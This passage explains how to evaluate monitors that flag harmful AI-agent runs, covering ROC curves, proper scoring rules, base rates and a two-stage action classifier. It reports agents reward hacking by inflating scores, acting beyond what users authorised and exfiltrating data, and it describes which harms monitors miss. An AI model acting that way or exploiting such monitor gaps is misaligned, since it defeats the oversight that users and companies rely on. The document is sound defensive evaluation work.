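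An analyst can also draw the whole curve on logarithmic axes. On an ordinary plot, the curves for C and D both seem to rise along the left edge. A logarithmic axis gives the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%, which makes the gap between the monitors visible. However, estimating the left end of the curve requires many harmless runs, because with only 1,000 of them, a single false alarm already gives a rate of 0.1%.

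Radiologists have long known some of these measures. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a practical review for radiologists, lists sensitivity (the detection rate) at a particular false-positive rate among the main concepts of ROC analysis. In machine learning, the convention owes much to research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argued that researchers had been judging these attacks by the wrong metrics, and took its emphasis on low false-positive rates from computer security.

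One of their examples compares two imaginary attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of the people it identifies, while the second is practically useless.

Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack, which classifies an example as training data if the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time when half the test examples were from the training data. But it was right for only 48% of the 1% of examples with the lowest error, where its classifications should have been most reliable. It did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified no training examples. Its 60% accuracy came largely from recognising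 examples that were *not* in the training data, and it was right for all of the 1% of examples with the highest error.

Their own attack applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Nobody can compute the exact likelihood ratio, because it requires the distribution of all models trained with and without the example. So they trained many models on random subsets of the data and recorded each model's error on the example. They fitted one normal curve to the errors of the models trained on it and another to the errors of the rest, and used the ratio of the two curves as the score. At low false-positive rates, the attack succeeded ten times as often as earlier ones.

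Researchers in that field still follow the convention. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses partial AUC and the detection rate at low false-positive rates as its main measures and gives full AUC only for reference. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends ROC curves on a logarithmic scale.

This reasoning only partly applies to monitors. An attacker who exposes a few people with certainty has succeeded, even if he misses many others. Auditors also care about low false-positive rates, because their time is limited, but they want to find as many harmful runs as they can. A monitor that found 0.1% of harmful runs with certainty would be of little use to them, even though it would do better than chance at the far left of the ROC curve.

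### Which harmless runs?

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that a monitor flags, so it depends on which harmless runs are tested. If those runs look nothing like harmful ones, even a crude monitor gets a good ROC curve. The curve is more informative when the harmless runs include some that a monitor is likely to mistake for harmful ones.

Reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the work, can easily be confused with honest failure, because both can leave the score higher than the real progress. Kezendirane (2026) built a test around this distinction in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An agent matches orders with delivery records and sees a completion score, which it can inflate in two known ways. Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying it and checking whether undoing the manipulation would lower the score. Sixty runs by a small agent, Llama 3.1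 8B, included 14 hacking attempts, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes, and the other two runs didn't count. In 29 of the honest failures, the score was higher than the real progress, and the AUCs compare the hacking attempts with only these 29.

The monitors gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flagged runs that scored 0.5 or higher. One prompt defined manipulation as the two known tricks, and the other defined it as anything that raises the task score without real progress.

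| Monitor and prompt | Hacking flagged (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, effect | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, known tricks | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, effect | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, known tricks | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |

Changing the prompt moved the Llama monitor from catching little with no false alarms to catching nearly everything while flagging more than half of the honest failures. Changing the threshold would have mostly the same effect. Replacing Llama with Gemini gave a better trade-off between catches and false alarms. Kezendirane notes that the models differ in much besides capability, so the test can't show that capability made the difference. In a pilot, an early prompt led the Llama monitor to give all 90 judgments the same score, 0.8, which made it as uninformative as monitor A.

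Gemini's two rows also show that a prompt can have a higher AUC but catch fewer hacking attempts at a fixed threshold, in this case because it scored more of them below 0.5. With 14 attempts, the difference in AUC is too small to mean much (the 95% interval for the AUC of 0.80 is 0.66 to 0.93). With 35 honest failures, one false alarm is already a rate of 2.9%, so the test can't show how either monitor would perform at a false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%.

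The Llama monitor's false alarms were less tied to failure than the test's design suggests. In a later study with another small agent and many more harmless runs, the monitor flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes when given the known-tricks prompt. Nearly all of those failures had scores below the real progress, so inflated scores can't have caused the flags. The monitor seems to have been prone to flagging ordinary work in general.

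The order of the monitors reversed on a third trick, which no prompt named. Gemini flagged none of the 25 scripted runs that used it, even with the effect prompt, although its explanations usually correctly described what the agent had done. With the known-tricks prompt and the full log of actions, the Llama monitor flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs, but each time it accused the agent of things that hadn't happened. A wrong explanation doesn't affect how runs are ranked, but an auditor who relied on it might well dismiss a true alarm. When the Llama monitor received extra structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs. All 25 hacking runs came from one script, so they show only that a monitor with a better curve for familiar harm can have a worse one for unfamiliar harm.

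The choice of harmless runs also explains why one monitor in the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues did well on one of its two kinds of misuse and barely better than guessing on the other. The monitor read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind it. Its AUC was 0.960 when a user split a harmful goal into requests that look innocent separately, but only 0.521 when a tool returned text with a harmful instruction planted in it. The harmless runs in the second test also contain planted instructions, but the agent ignores them and finishes the user's task, so a monitor that reacts to alarming text finds it in both groups. A monitor that read the same conversation but judged only the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.952 on split requests and 0.985 on planted instructions. The first monitor would presumably have had a high AUC on planted instructions too if the harmless runs had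 contained none.

Pramod and colleagues made an even harder comparison for split requests. They copied each harmful run up to the point where the agent committed to something harmful and had the agent refuse there instead. Monitors that judge actions separated the harmful runs from these copies with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.91, depending on the model. At thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs, most models still flagged between 28% and 48% of the refusals.

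Whether a flagged refusal is a false alarm depends on what the audits are for. The agent did nothing wrong, but the user was trying to do harm, and a company might want to know about that. If it doesn't, refusals could take up a large part of the budget. Suppose that 1% of the company's harmless runs end in such a refusal and the monitor flags 40% of them. In 100,000 runs, that makes about 400 false alarms, against a budget of 1,000 audits. The ROC curve depends on what kinds of harmless runs there are, though not on how many runs are harmful. If a company's agents start to receive more hostile requests, its false-positive rate will rise even though the monitor is the same.

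### When the flag comes

AUC treats a flag on a run's first message and a flag on its last one alike. Pramod and colleagues also measured timing. For each harmful run they marked a window, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until the action that achieves the harmful goal, and they counted the runs in which the monitor's first flag fell inside it. These are their results for split requests, with the Gemma 4 26B model as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

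| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Detection rate | First flag inside the window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current message, the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, the overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a first model extracts from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC has by far the worst timing. Almost all of the shortfall comes from flags that are too early, often on preparatory steps that are harmless in themselves. Part of it comes from how timing is defined. The monitor that judges intent also scores the user's messages, and it often flags the request just before the agent acts on it. Adjusted for that, it does about as well as the monitor that judges actions over the whole conversation. The timing figures are also somewhat too high,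 because the researchers picked each threshold on the same runs they used for the results. With thresholds from separate runs, the share inside the window was lower by about 12 percentage points on average.

How much the timing of a flag matters depends on what the flag triggers. If staff audit runs after they have finished, an early flag causes little trouble, because it sends staff to the right run and they can read on to the harmful part. If a flag stops the agent immediately, an early one interrupts work before the agent has committed to anything harmful, and a late one comes after the damage is done, when stolen data, for example, can no longer be retrieved. A company that blocks runs automatically would learn almost nothing about flag timing from the AUCs, which are within 0.008 of each other for three of the four monitors.

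## Proper scoring rules for rare events

One monitor can rank cases better while another gives better-calibrated probabilities, as with Qwen3Guard and LLaDA-Guard. A proper scoring rule combines both properties in one number. It penalizes probability forecasts so that the expected penalty is lowest when forecasters report the probabilities they believe. Such rules are standard for weather forecasts, and developers train most classifiers with one. When harm is rare, however, finding harmful runs barely improves a monitor's score under the best-known rule.

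### Two penalties for a stated probability

Write q for the probability of harm that a monitor states for a run, and let y be 1 if the run is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap:

(q − y)²

The logarithmic score, also called log loss, gives a penalty of −ln q for a harmful run and −ln(1 − q) for a harmless one, where q is the monitor's stated probability that the run is harmful. The analyst averages the penalties over all runs, and a lower average is better.

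If a monitor assigns a harmful run a 10% probability of harm, its Brier penalty is 0.81 and its logarithmic penalty is 2.30. At 0.01%, the penalties are 0.9998 and 9.21. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches 0 and is infinite at 0.

To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a run has probability p of being harmful, as far as the monitor can tell, and the monitor states q. The expected penalty is

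p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. Reporting the true belief, q = p, is therefore the only way to minimize the expected penalty, which makes the Brier score *strictly* proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because the derivative of its expected penalty with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q < p and positive when q > p.

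Some natural penalties fail this test. With the plain gap |q − y|, the expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below 50%. Monitor A could halve its penalty by scoring every run 0 instead of 0.02%. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that the square is the only power of the gap that is proper. The error rate at a threshold of 50% is proper but not strictly so, because every q on the correct side of 50% gives the same expected error rate. For example, a run with a 1.8% chance of harm could be scored 0 or 40% with no difference in expected error rate.

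### The scores of monitors A and B

Monitor A gives all 100,000 runs 0.02%, so its Brier score is 0.0002 × 0.9998, or about 0.00020.

Monitor B gives only verdicts. If an analyst reads them as probabilities of 1 and 0, each of the 982 false alarms and each of the 2 misses gets the full penalty of 1. B's Brier score is then 984 / 100,000, or 0.0098, about 49 times A's. B's logarithmic score is infinite.

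That reading misrepresents B, because a flag is a reason to audit a run and doesn't mean that harm is certain. If the analyst recalibrates B to assign a 1.8% probability of harm to the 1,000 flagged runs and 0.002% to the 99,000 others, B's Brier score drops to 0.000197, only 1.6% better than A's. Yet auditors find 18 harmful runs using B and 0.2 on average using A. Under the logarithmic score, B gets 0.00114 and A gets 0.00190, so B is better by about 40%.

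### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which show where B's advantage goes. Group the runs by score. Let w be the share of runs in a group, q their common score and h the share of them that are harmful. By the same algebra as in the proof above, with h in place of p, the average penalty within a group is (q − h)² + h(1 − h). Over all groups,

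Brier = Σ w(q − h)² + Σ w h(1 − h).

The second sum is the average variance of y within groups. The total variance of y is π(1 − π), where π is the base rate, and it equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them, Σ w(h − π)². Substituting gives

Brier = Σ w(q − h)² − Σ w(h − π)² + π(1 − π),

or reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

Reliability is the calibration term, and despite its name, lower is better. It is 0 for a calibrated monitor. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies of harm are from the base rate. Uncertainty is the same for every monitor, here 0.00020.

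| Monitor | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.000200 |
| B, verdicts read as 0 and 1 | 0.009643 | 0.000003 | 0.009840 |
| B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.000003 | 0.000197 |
| 0.61 for harmful runs, 0.60 for harmless ones | 0.359958 | 0.000200 | 0.359958 |
| 1 for harmful runs, 0 for harmless ones | 0 | 0.000200 | 0 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive interpretation, in which each term is a difference between two Brier scores. Reliability is how much recalibration improves a monitor's score, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated monitor scores than one that always outputs the base rate. Recalibration improves B's score by 0.0096, which makes it 0.0000032 better than A's. The forecast specialists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability but can't improve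 resolution.

Resolution is similar to discrimination, except that it ignores the order of the scores. A monitor with no resolution, such as A, can't discriminate. The invented monitor that gave harmful runs 0% and harmless runs 0.02% has full resolution, because its two scores separate the runs perfectly, but its AUC is 0 because the scores are in the wrong order. Reversing that order would raise its AUC to 1.

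*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score has its own version of Murphy's terms. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) draws on earlier theorems to show how resolution relates to ROC curves when the analyst recalibrates with isotonic regression, which never reverses the ranking of cases. One recalibrated forecast has at least as much resolution as another under every proper score exactly when its ROC curve is nowhere lower. When two ROC curves cross, the choice of score can decide which monitor ranks higher.

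### Why finding 18 of 20 earns 1.6%

For a calibrated monitor with only two scores, resolution as a share of uncertainty equals

(detection rate − false-positive rate) × (precision − share of passed runs that are harmful).

When harm is rare and false alarms are few relative to harmless runs, this improvement is close to the detection rate times precision. For B that is 0.90 × 0.018, or about 1.6%. Even if all 20 harmful runs were among B's 1,000 flags, the improvement on A would be only 2%, because precision would still be 2%. The Brier score penalizes B for low precision, even though auditors with time for 1,000 runs have already accepted it.

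This can put monitors in the wrong order. Suppose monitor E assigns a probability of 100% to 2 of the harmful runs and 0.018% to every other run. It is calibrated, and it improves on A's Brier score by 10%, six times as much as B does. But after those 2 runs the auditors would have to pick at random, so in 1,000 audits they would find about 2.2 harmful runs, compared with 18 using B.

A theorem about two-way decisions explains the result. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c. Someone who trusts the probabilities should then flag a run if q is at least c. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) showed that essentially every proper score is a weighted average of the losses from such decisions over all thresholds c from 0 to 1. Buja and colleagues trace earlier versions of the theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966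 and to Savage in 1971.

For the Brier score, a short calculation finds the weights. A harmless run with score q is a false alarm at every threshold below q. With a constant weight of 2, the losses add up to

∫₀^q 2c dc = q².

A harmful run with score q is a miss at every threshold above q, and the losses add up to

∫_q^1 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − q)².

These are the two Brier penalties, so the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. (Some works give the weight as 1, which changes no comparison.)

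A and the recalibrated B both flag everything at thresholds below 0.002% and nothing at thresholds above 1.8%. They make different decisions only between those two values, where less than 2% of the Brier score's weight lies. B is often far better in that range, with a loss 85% lower than A's at a threshold of 0.1% and 40% lower at 1%. Almost all the remaining weight is on thresholds higher than any probability B assigns, such as 50%, where a wasted audit is as bad as a missed harmful run. E does well because its two certain cases count at every threshold up to 100%.

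### Moving the weight

The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1 / (c(1 − c)), which grows without limit towards 0 and 1. This weight is uniform on the log-odds scale, where the range from 0.002% to 1.8% spans 6.8 units and the range from 1.8% to 98.2% spans only 8.0. B therefore gets much more credit for its performance at low thresholds, and improves on A by 40%, while E improves on A by only 9%.

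But the logarithmic score also responds strongly to differences that don't matter to auditors. Suppose B gave the runs it passes a probability of one in a billion instead of 0.002%. The list of runs to audit would stay the same and the Brier score would barely change, but B's improvement under the logarithmic score would fall from 40% to 31%, entirely because of the 2 harmful runs it missed. The correct probability for the passed runs is also hard to find, since it depends on how many harmful runs nobody caught. Buja and colleagues add that a model fitted for accuracy at both extremes can classify badly at both.

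They recommend choosing the weights to suit the decision. Their Beta family of scores weights threshold c by

c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic score. As α and β increase while staying equal, the weight concentrates around 50% and the score approaches the plain error rate. Choosing α and β so that α / (α + β) = c centres the weight on another threshold c, and larger values concentrate it more tightly. For example, α = 1 and β = 99 centre the weight on 1%, with 83% of it between 0.002% and 1.8%. The score is still strictly proper, because every range of thresholds has some weight.

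Raw scores such as 0.000197 are hard to read, so forecasters often convert them into skill scores:

skill = 1 − (monitor's score / score for always stating the base rate).

Skill is 0% for monitor A and 100% for a perfect monitor. The table gives skill under the three sets of weights.

| Monitor | Harmful runs found in 1,000 audits | Brier | Logarithmic | Beta (α = 1, β = 99) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
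| A | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B, verdicts read as 0 and 1 | 18 | −4,821% | −∞ | 40% |
| B, recalibrated | 18 | 1.6% | 40% | 48% |
| E | 2.2 | 10% | 9% | 10% |

A skill score makes a tiny difference visible but keeps monitors tested on the same runs in the same order, so E is still ahead of the recalibrated B in the Brier column. The Beta score changes the order. It even puts B's raw verdicts well ahead of A, because giving a flag a probability of 100% instead of 1.8% leads to the wrong decision only at thresholds above 1.8%, and the Beta score gives those thresholds little weight.

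*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives an example in which the Brier and logarithmic scores rank two real forecasts in opposite orders. According to the paper, there is no obvious reason in general to prefer one strictly proper score over another. The choice therefore has to depend on the decision the forecasts will inform.

A company may know only that its threshold lies somewhere between, say, 0.1% and 2%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Brier score to this case. The analyst raises every score below the range to its lower end, reduces every score above it to its upper end, and calculates the Brier score as usual. The analyst then adjusts the true labels, 0 and 1, in the same way and subtracts their Brier score. The result is proportional to the average decision loss within the range. Between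 0.1% and 2%, B's loss is about 38% lower than A's, and E's is 10% lower than A's. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't penalise errors that stay on one side of the range.

Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, using the Brier score over all decision thresholds and then over only those between 1.66% and 3%. They chose that range because guidelines disagree on whether preventive treatment should start at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The model they had adapted to a threshold of 2% had the worst score over all thresholds, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model that led to the best treatment decisions.

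### The dispute over a single number

Statisticians disagree about whether AUC or a proper score is the better summary. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, called AUC "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure of the loss from errors. He showed that, for a user who always picks the threshold with the lowest loss, AUC is equivalent to averaging that loss over different assumptions about how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm. The weight on each assumption depends on the classifier's own scores. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with different rulers, because one classifier's AUC might treat a miss as typically ten times as serious as a false alarm, and another's might treat it as twice as serious. The seriousness of a miss depends on the harm, whichever monitor the company buys.

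Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. Its default is a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks at equal costs. That default would be a poor choice for rare harm because it puts about 0.1% of its weight on thresholds below 1.8%, less than the Brier score does. With this default, monitor B would score about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hand advises researchers who know something about their costs to use a distribution that reflects them, though.

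Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users always find the best threshold. They instead assume that someone picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, with all cost ratios equally likely. Expected loss then falls linearly as AUC rises, and neither the choice of case nor the distribution of cost ratios depends on the classifier. This answers the charge of incoherence, but a company is unlikely to set its threshold from a randomly chosen case.

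They also show that the H measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, whose weights depend on the base rate as well as the costs. Its even weighting would put about 90% of the weight on the thresholds at which A and B differ, and B's loss would be 80% lower than A's. For rare harm this is a much better default than Hand's. But it is still only a default, and its weight shifts towards lower thresholds whenever harm becomes rarer, even if the company's costs stay the same.

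AUC has a more natural meaning for audits, which Hand himself describes for medical screening. If the share of cases inspected is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the average detection rate is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC, which approximately equals the AUC when harm is rare. Unlike the Brier score, AUC puts monitors B (0.945) and E (0.55) in the right order for the auditors. But budgets of up to 1,000 audits cover only 1% of the range being averaged, so AUC can still hide differences like the one between monitors C and D.

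*A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012), ties the choice of measure to how people set the threshold. It compares two models on the same data, a naive Bayes model with an AUC of 0.791 and a decision tree with an AUC of 0.671. The tree had the better Brier score, 0.231 against 0.328. If users trust the scores as probabilities and set the threshold equal to the cost ratio, the expected losses are exactly those Brier scores, so the tree has the lower loss. If users instead let the cost ratio determine what share of cases to flag, the naive Bayes model has the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248. Its scores ranked cases well but were poor probabilities, and flagging a set share of cases doesn't require accurate probabilities.

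Flores and colleagues recently argued for proper scores. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, while proper scores appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. They consider this a mistake because in most real uses each decision is made independently and nobody knows the exact threshold in advance. They also object to the common advice to report AUC together with calibration error, since nobody can say how to trade one off against the other. A proper score measures discrimination and calibration on the same scale.

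For B's raw verdicts, however, that common scale makes the calibration term about 3,000 times as large as resolution, even though calibration error doesn't matter to a company that only wants a list of runs to audit. Flores and colleagues recommend proper scores for independent decisions with an uncertain threshold. For a fixed budget, where flagging one case means leaving out another, they recommend precision or detection among the flagged cases, and AUC if the budget is unknown. So their argument doesn't favour the Brier score for choosing audits. Auditors who know they can check 1,000 runs should compare how many harmful ones each monitor puts in its top 1,000.

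### Training a monitor with a proper score

A developer can also use a proper score as the penalty in training. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the penalty is lowest when the monitor outputs the true probability of harm given everything in the record. In this ideal case, training produces a monitor that is calibrated and has the best possible ROC curve.

Real training stops well short of the ideal, so it matters how strongly a score rewards improvement along the way. Suppose a monitor could learn to recognise a group of runs of which 1.8% are harmful, like those that B flags, but still assigns each of them the base-rate probability of 0.02%. Its expected Brier penalty on those runs is only 1.8% higher than it would be with the correct probability, while its expected logarithmic penalty is 70% higher. Both scores are strictly proper, but training on the Brier score rewards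 the monitor very little for learning to recognise the group.

A model that is too simple to match the true probabilities will be wrong somewhere, and the weights affect where. Buja and colleagues show that fitting a separate model for each threshold never gives a higher total loss on the fitted data than fitting one model for all of them. They expect tailored weights to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, and less with flexible ones. This suggests that tailored weights would help a linear probe on a large language model's activations more than a monitor built on the language model itself, which is very flexible.

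*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the Beta family to agents that estimate their chance of succeeding at a task. Changing α and β changes which mistakes the score emphasises, but not whether it is proper. Making α small relative to β puts more weight on low thresholds, which the paper uses to penalise agents that give a high estimate and then fail. For a monitor that estimates the probability of harm, the same setting would emphasise the low probabilities at which audits happen.

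The labels limit what any such penalty can achieve. If auditors recognise only two-thirds of harmful runs, the monitor minimises its expected penalty by reporting 2% for a run with a 3% chance of harm, because it learns to predict what auditors will find. The ranking of runs stays correct if auditors are equally likely to miss every kind of harm. If they mostly miss subtle harm, the monitor learns to rank subtle harm too low. And if the company labels only the runs it audits, the monitor incurs no penalty for harmful runs it passes. Auditing a random sample of passed runs would fix this in principle, but at a base rate of 0.02%, a sample of 1,000 would contain a harmful run less than a fifth of the time.

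Propriety also depends on the monitor having no other incentive. A developer tired of false alarms might add a small penalty for suspicion, say 0.04 × q, to the Brier penalty. The monitor would then minimize its expected total penalty by reporting q = p − 0.02, or 0 if p is below 2%. The best answer for B's 1,000 flagged runs would be 0, the same as for the other 99,000, so the auditors would again have to choose runs at random.

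## Base rates and the share of alarms that are false

Only 1.8% of monitor B's flags are correct, although it catches 90% of the harmful runs and flags fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule shows how a low base rate leads to this result. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A probability of 1.8% is odds of about 1 to 55.

### Bayes' rule for flags

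Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. A randomly chosen run is harmful and flagged with probability πd, and harmless and flagged with probability (1 − π)f. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a flagged run is harmful:

odds after a flag = π / (1 − π) × d / f

The first factor is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio of a flag. Their product is the odds that a flagged case is harmful, and precision is those odds divided by one plus those odds. For B, the prior odds are 20 to 99,980, or 1 to 4,999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.0098, or about 92. A flag from B is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of harm by about 92, but that raises them only to about 92 to 4,999, which gives a precision of 1.8%.

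For at least half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate f can be no higher than about the base rate times the detection rate, π × d. With B's detection rate and a base rate of 0.02%, this limit is 0.018%, or 18 false alarms in 100,000 runs instead of 982. Better detection can't make up the difference, because raising B's detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the likelihood ratio by a ninth, while halving its false-positive rate would double it.

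### The argument from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyses software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

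Axelsson imagines a site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even software that detects every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If its detection rate drops to 70%, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if its false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the false-positive rate limits how well a detector of rare events can perform.

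At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, Axelsson's site would have about 100 false alarms a day (he groups the records into events of ten). Staff might have time to investigate them all, but he believed they would soon learn to ignore them. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

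This part of the argument is weaker than the arithmetic. A company can employ B's auditors to read every flag, even if they know in advance that 98% will be false. They might still overlook harmful runs, and there is some reason to worry about this because the paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Axelsson was not concerned about records without an alarm because they almost never belong to an intrusion, but that is mostly because intrusions are rare. For a monitor that flags a fraction d of harmful runs and f of harmless ones, the odds of harm after a pass are the prior odds times (1 − d) / (1 − f). A pass from monitor B cuts the odds of harm to about a tenth of the prior odds. This reduction is a better measure of the pass's value than the share of passed runs that are harmless, which is 99.998%.

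He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more log data without a matching increase in intrusions. That may not happen with AI agents, because when the agents do the harm, more runs probably mean more harm, and the base rate may stay the same. Precision would then stay the same too, but a company that doubled its runs would get twice as many false alarms at the same threshold.

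### A classifier in use

Anthropic reduces false positives from its Claude Code classifier partly by limiting which calls the classifier reads. Claude Code automatically allows file searches and other tools that can't change anything, as well as edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and other calls that could do more damage go to the classifier. This raises the base rate of harmful calls among those it reads. Hypothetically, if 1 in 10,000 calls were harmful and the exemptions removed 90% of calls, all of them harmless, about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining calls would be harmful. The drawback is that the classifier can't catch harm done through an exempt call.

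The classifier is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its first stage gives a one-word decision and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Its second stage reasons step by step about the same input, which contains only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and leaves out tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. A version that read only the tool calls missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

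Anthropic used three test sets. The first has 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second has 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. These come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The third has 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, many of them disguised.

| Test set | Error | First stage | Both stages |
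|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real calls | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On real cases, the second stage removes 95% of the false alarms but loses about a ninth of the detections. The likelihood ratio of a flag rises from about 11 (93.4 / 8.5) to about 208 (83 / 0.4). This is an excellent trade for the precision of the flags, but a worse one for users who care mainly about missed dangerous actions, because the share of misses more than doubles.

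Those misses are hard to fix. In most of the ones Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The same overwrite could be harmless in another session where the user had asked for it. Anthropic tried changing the prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

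Anthropic gives no base rate, so the next table covers three assumed rates. It shows what both stages would flag in a million classified calls, using the detection rate from the 52 real cases.

| Assumed base rate | Harmful calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

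The first stage alone would have a precision of 1.1% at the highest of these base rates. Axelsson's point about detection also holds here, since replacing the 83% detection rate with the 94.3% from the synthetic attempts would raise precision in the top row only from 17% to 19%. The uncertainty from having 52 cases therefore matters little for precision, but a lot for how much harm gets through.

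A precision of 2% is tolerable when a false alarm makes the agent retry once, but it would be much harder to tolerate if a person had to investigate all 4,000.

The unit in this table is a tool call, but counting runs instead would change precision little. Suppose every run has 50 classified calls and every harmful run has exactly one harmful call. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 calls is then 1 in 200 runs. But if errors are independent, 18% of harmless runs get at least one false flag, so the likelihood ratio of a flagged run is only about 5. Precision is therefore 2.3% per run, close to the 2% per call. Combining the base rate per run with the error rates per call would wrongly give a precision of 51%.

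Several flags in one run can be stronger evidence than one. Claude Code stops the agent and escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If the classifier's errors were independent, likelihood ratios would multiply, and two flags would have a ratio of about 43,000. In practice the errors are surely correlated, because an agent that has just had a harmless command blocked will often try a similar one, which the classifier is likely to block for the same reason.

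### What is known about real base rates

It is tempting to estimate the base rate from the number of flags. If a monitor flags a share r of all runs, then r = πd + (1 − π)f, which gives

π = (r − f) / (d − f).

This estimate works when harm is common, but when harm is rare, r and f are almost equal, and a tiny error in f makes the estimate badly wrong. In the table above, the classifier raises 4,008 flags per million calls at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and 4,083 at 1 in 10,000. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.400% to 0.408% would add about as many flags as that tenfold increase in the base rate.

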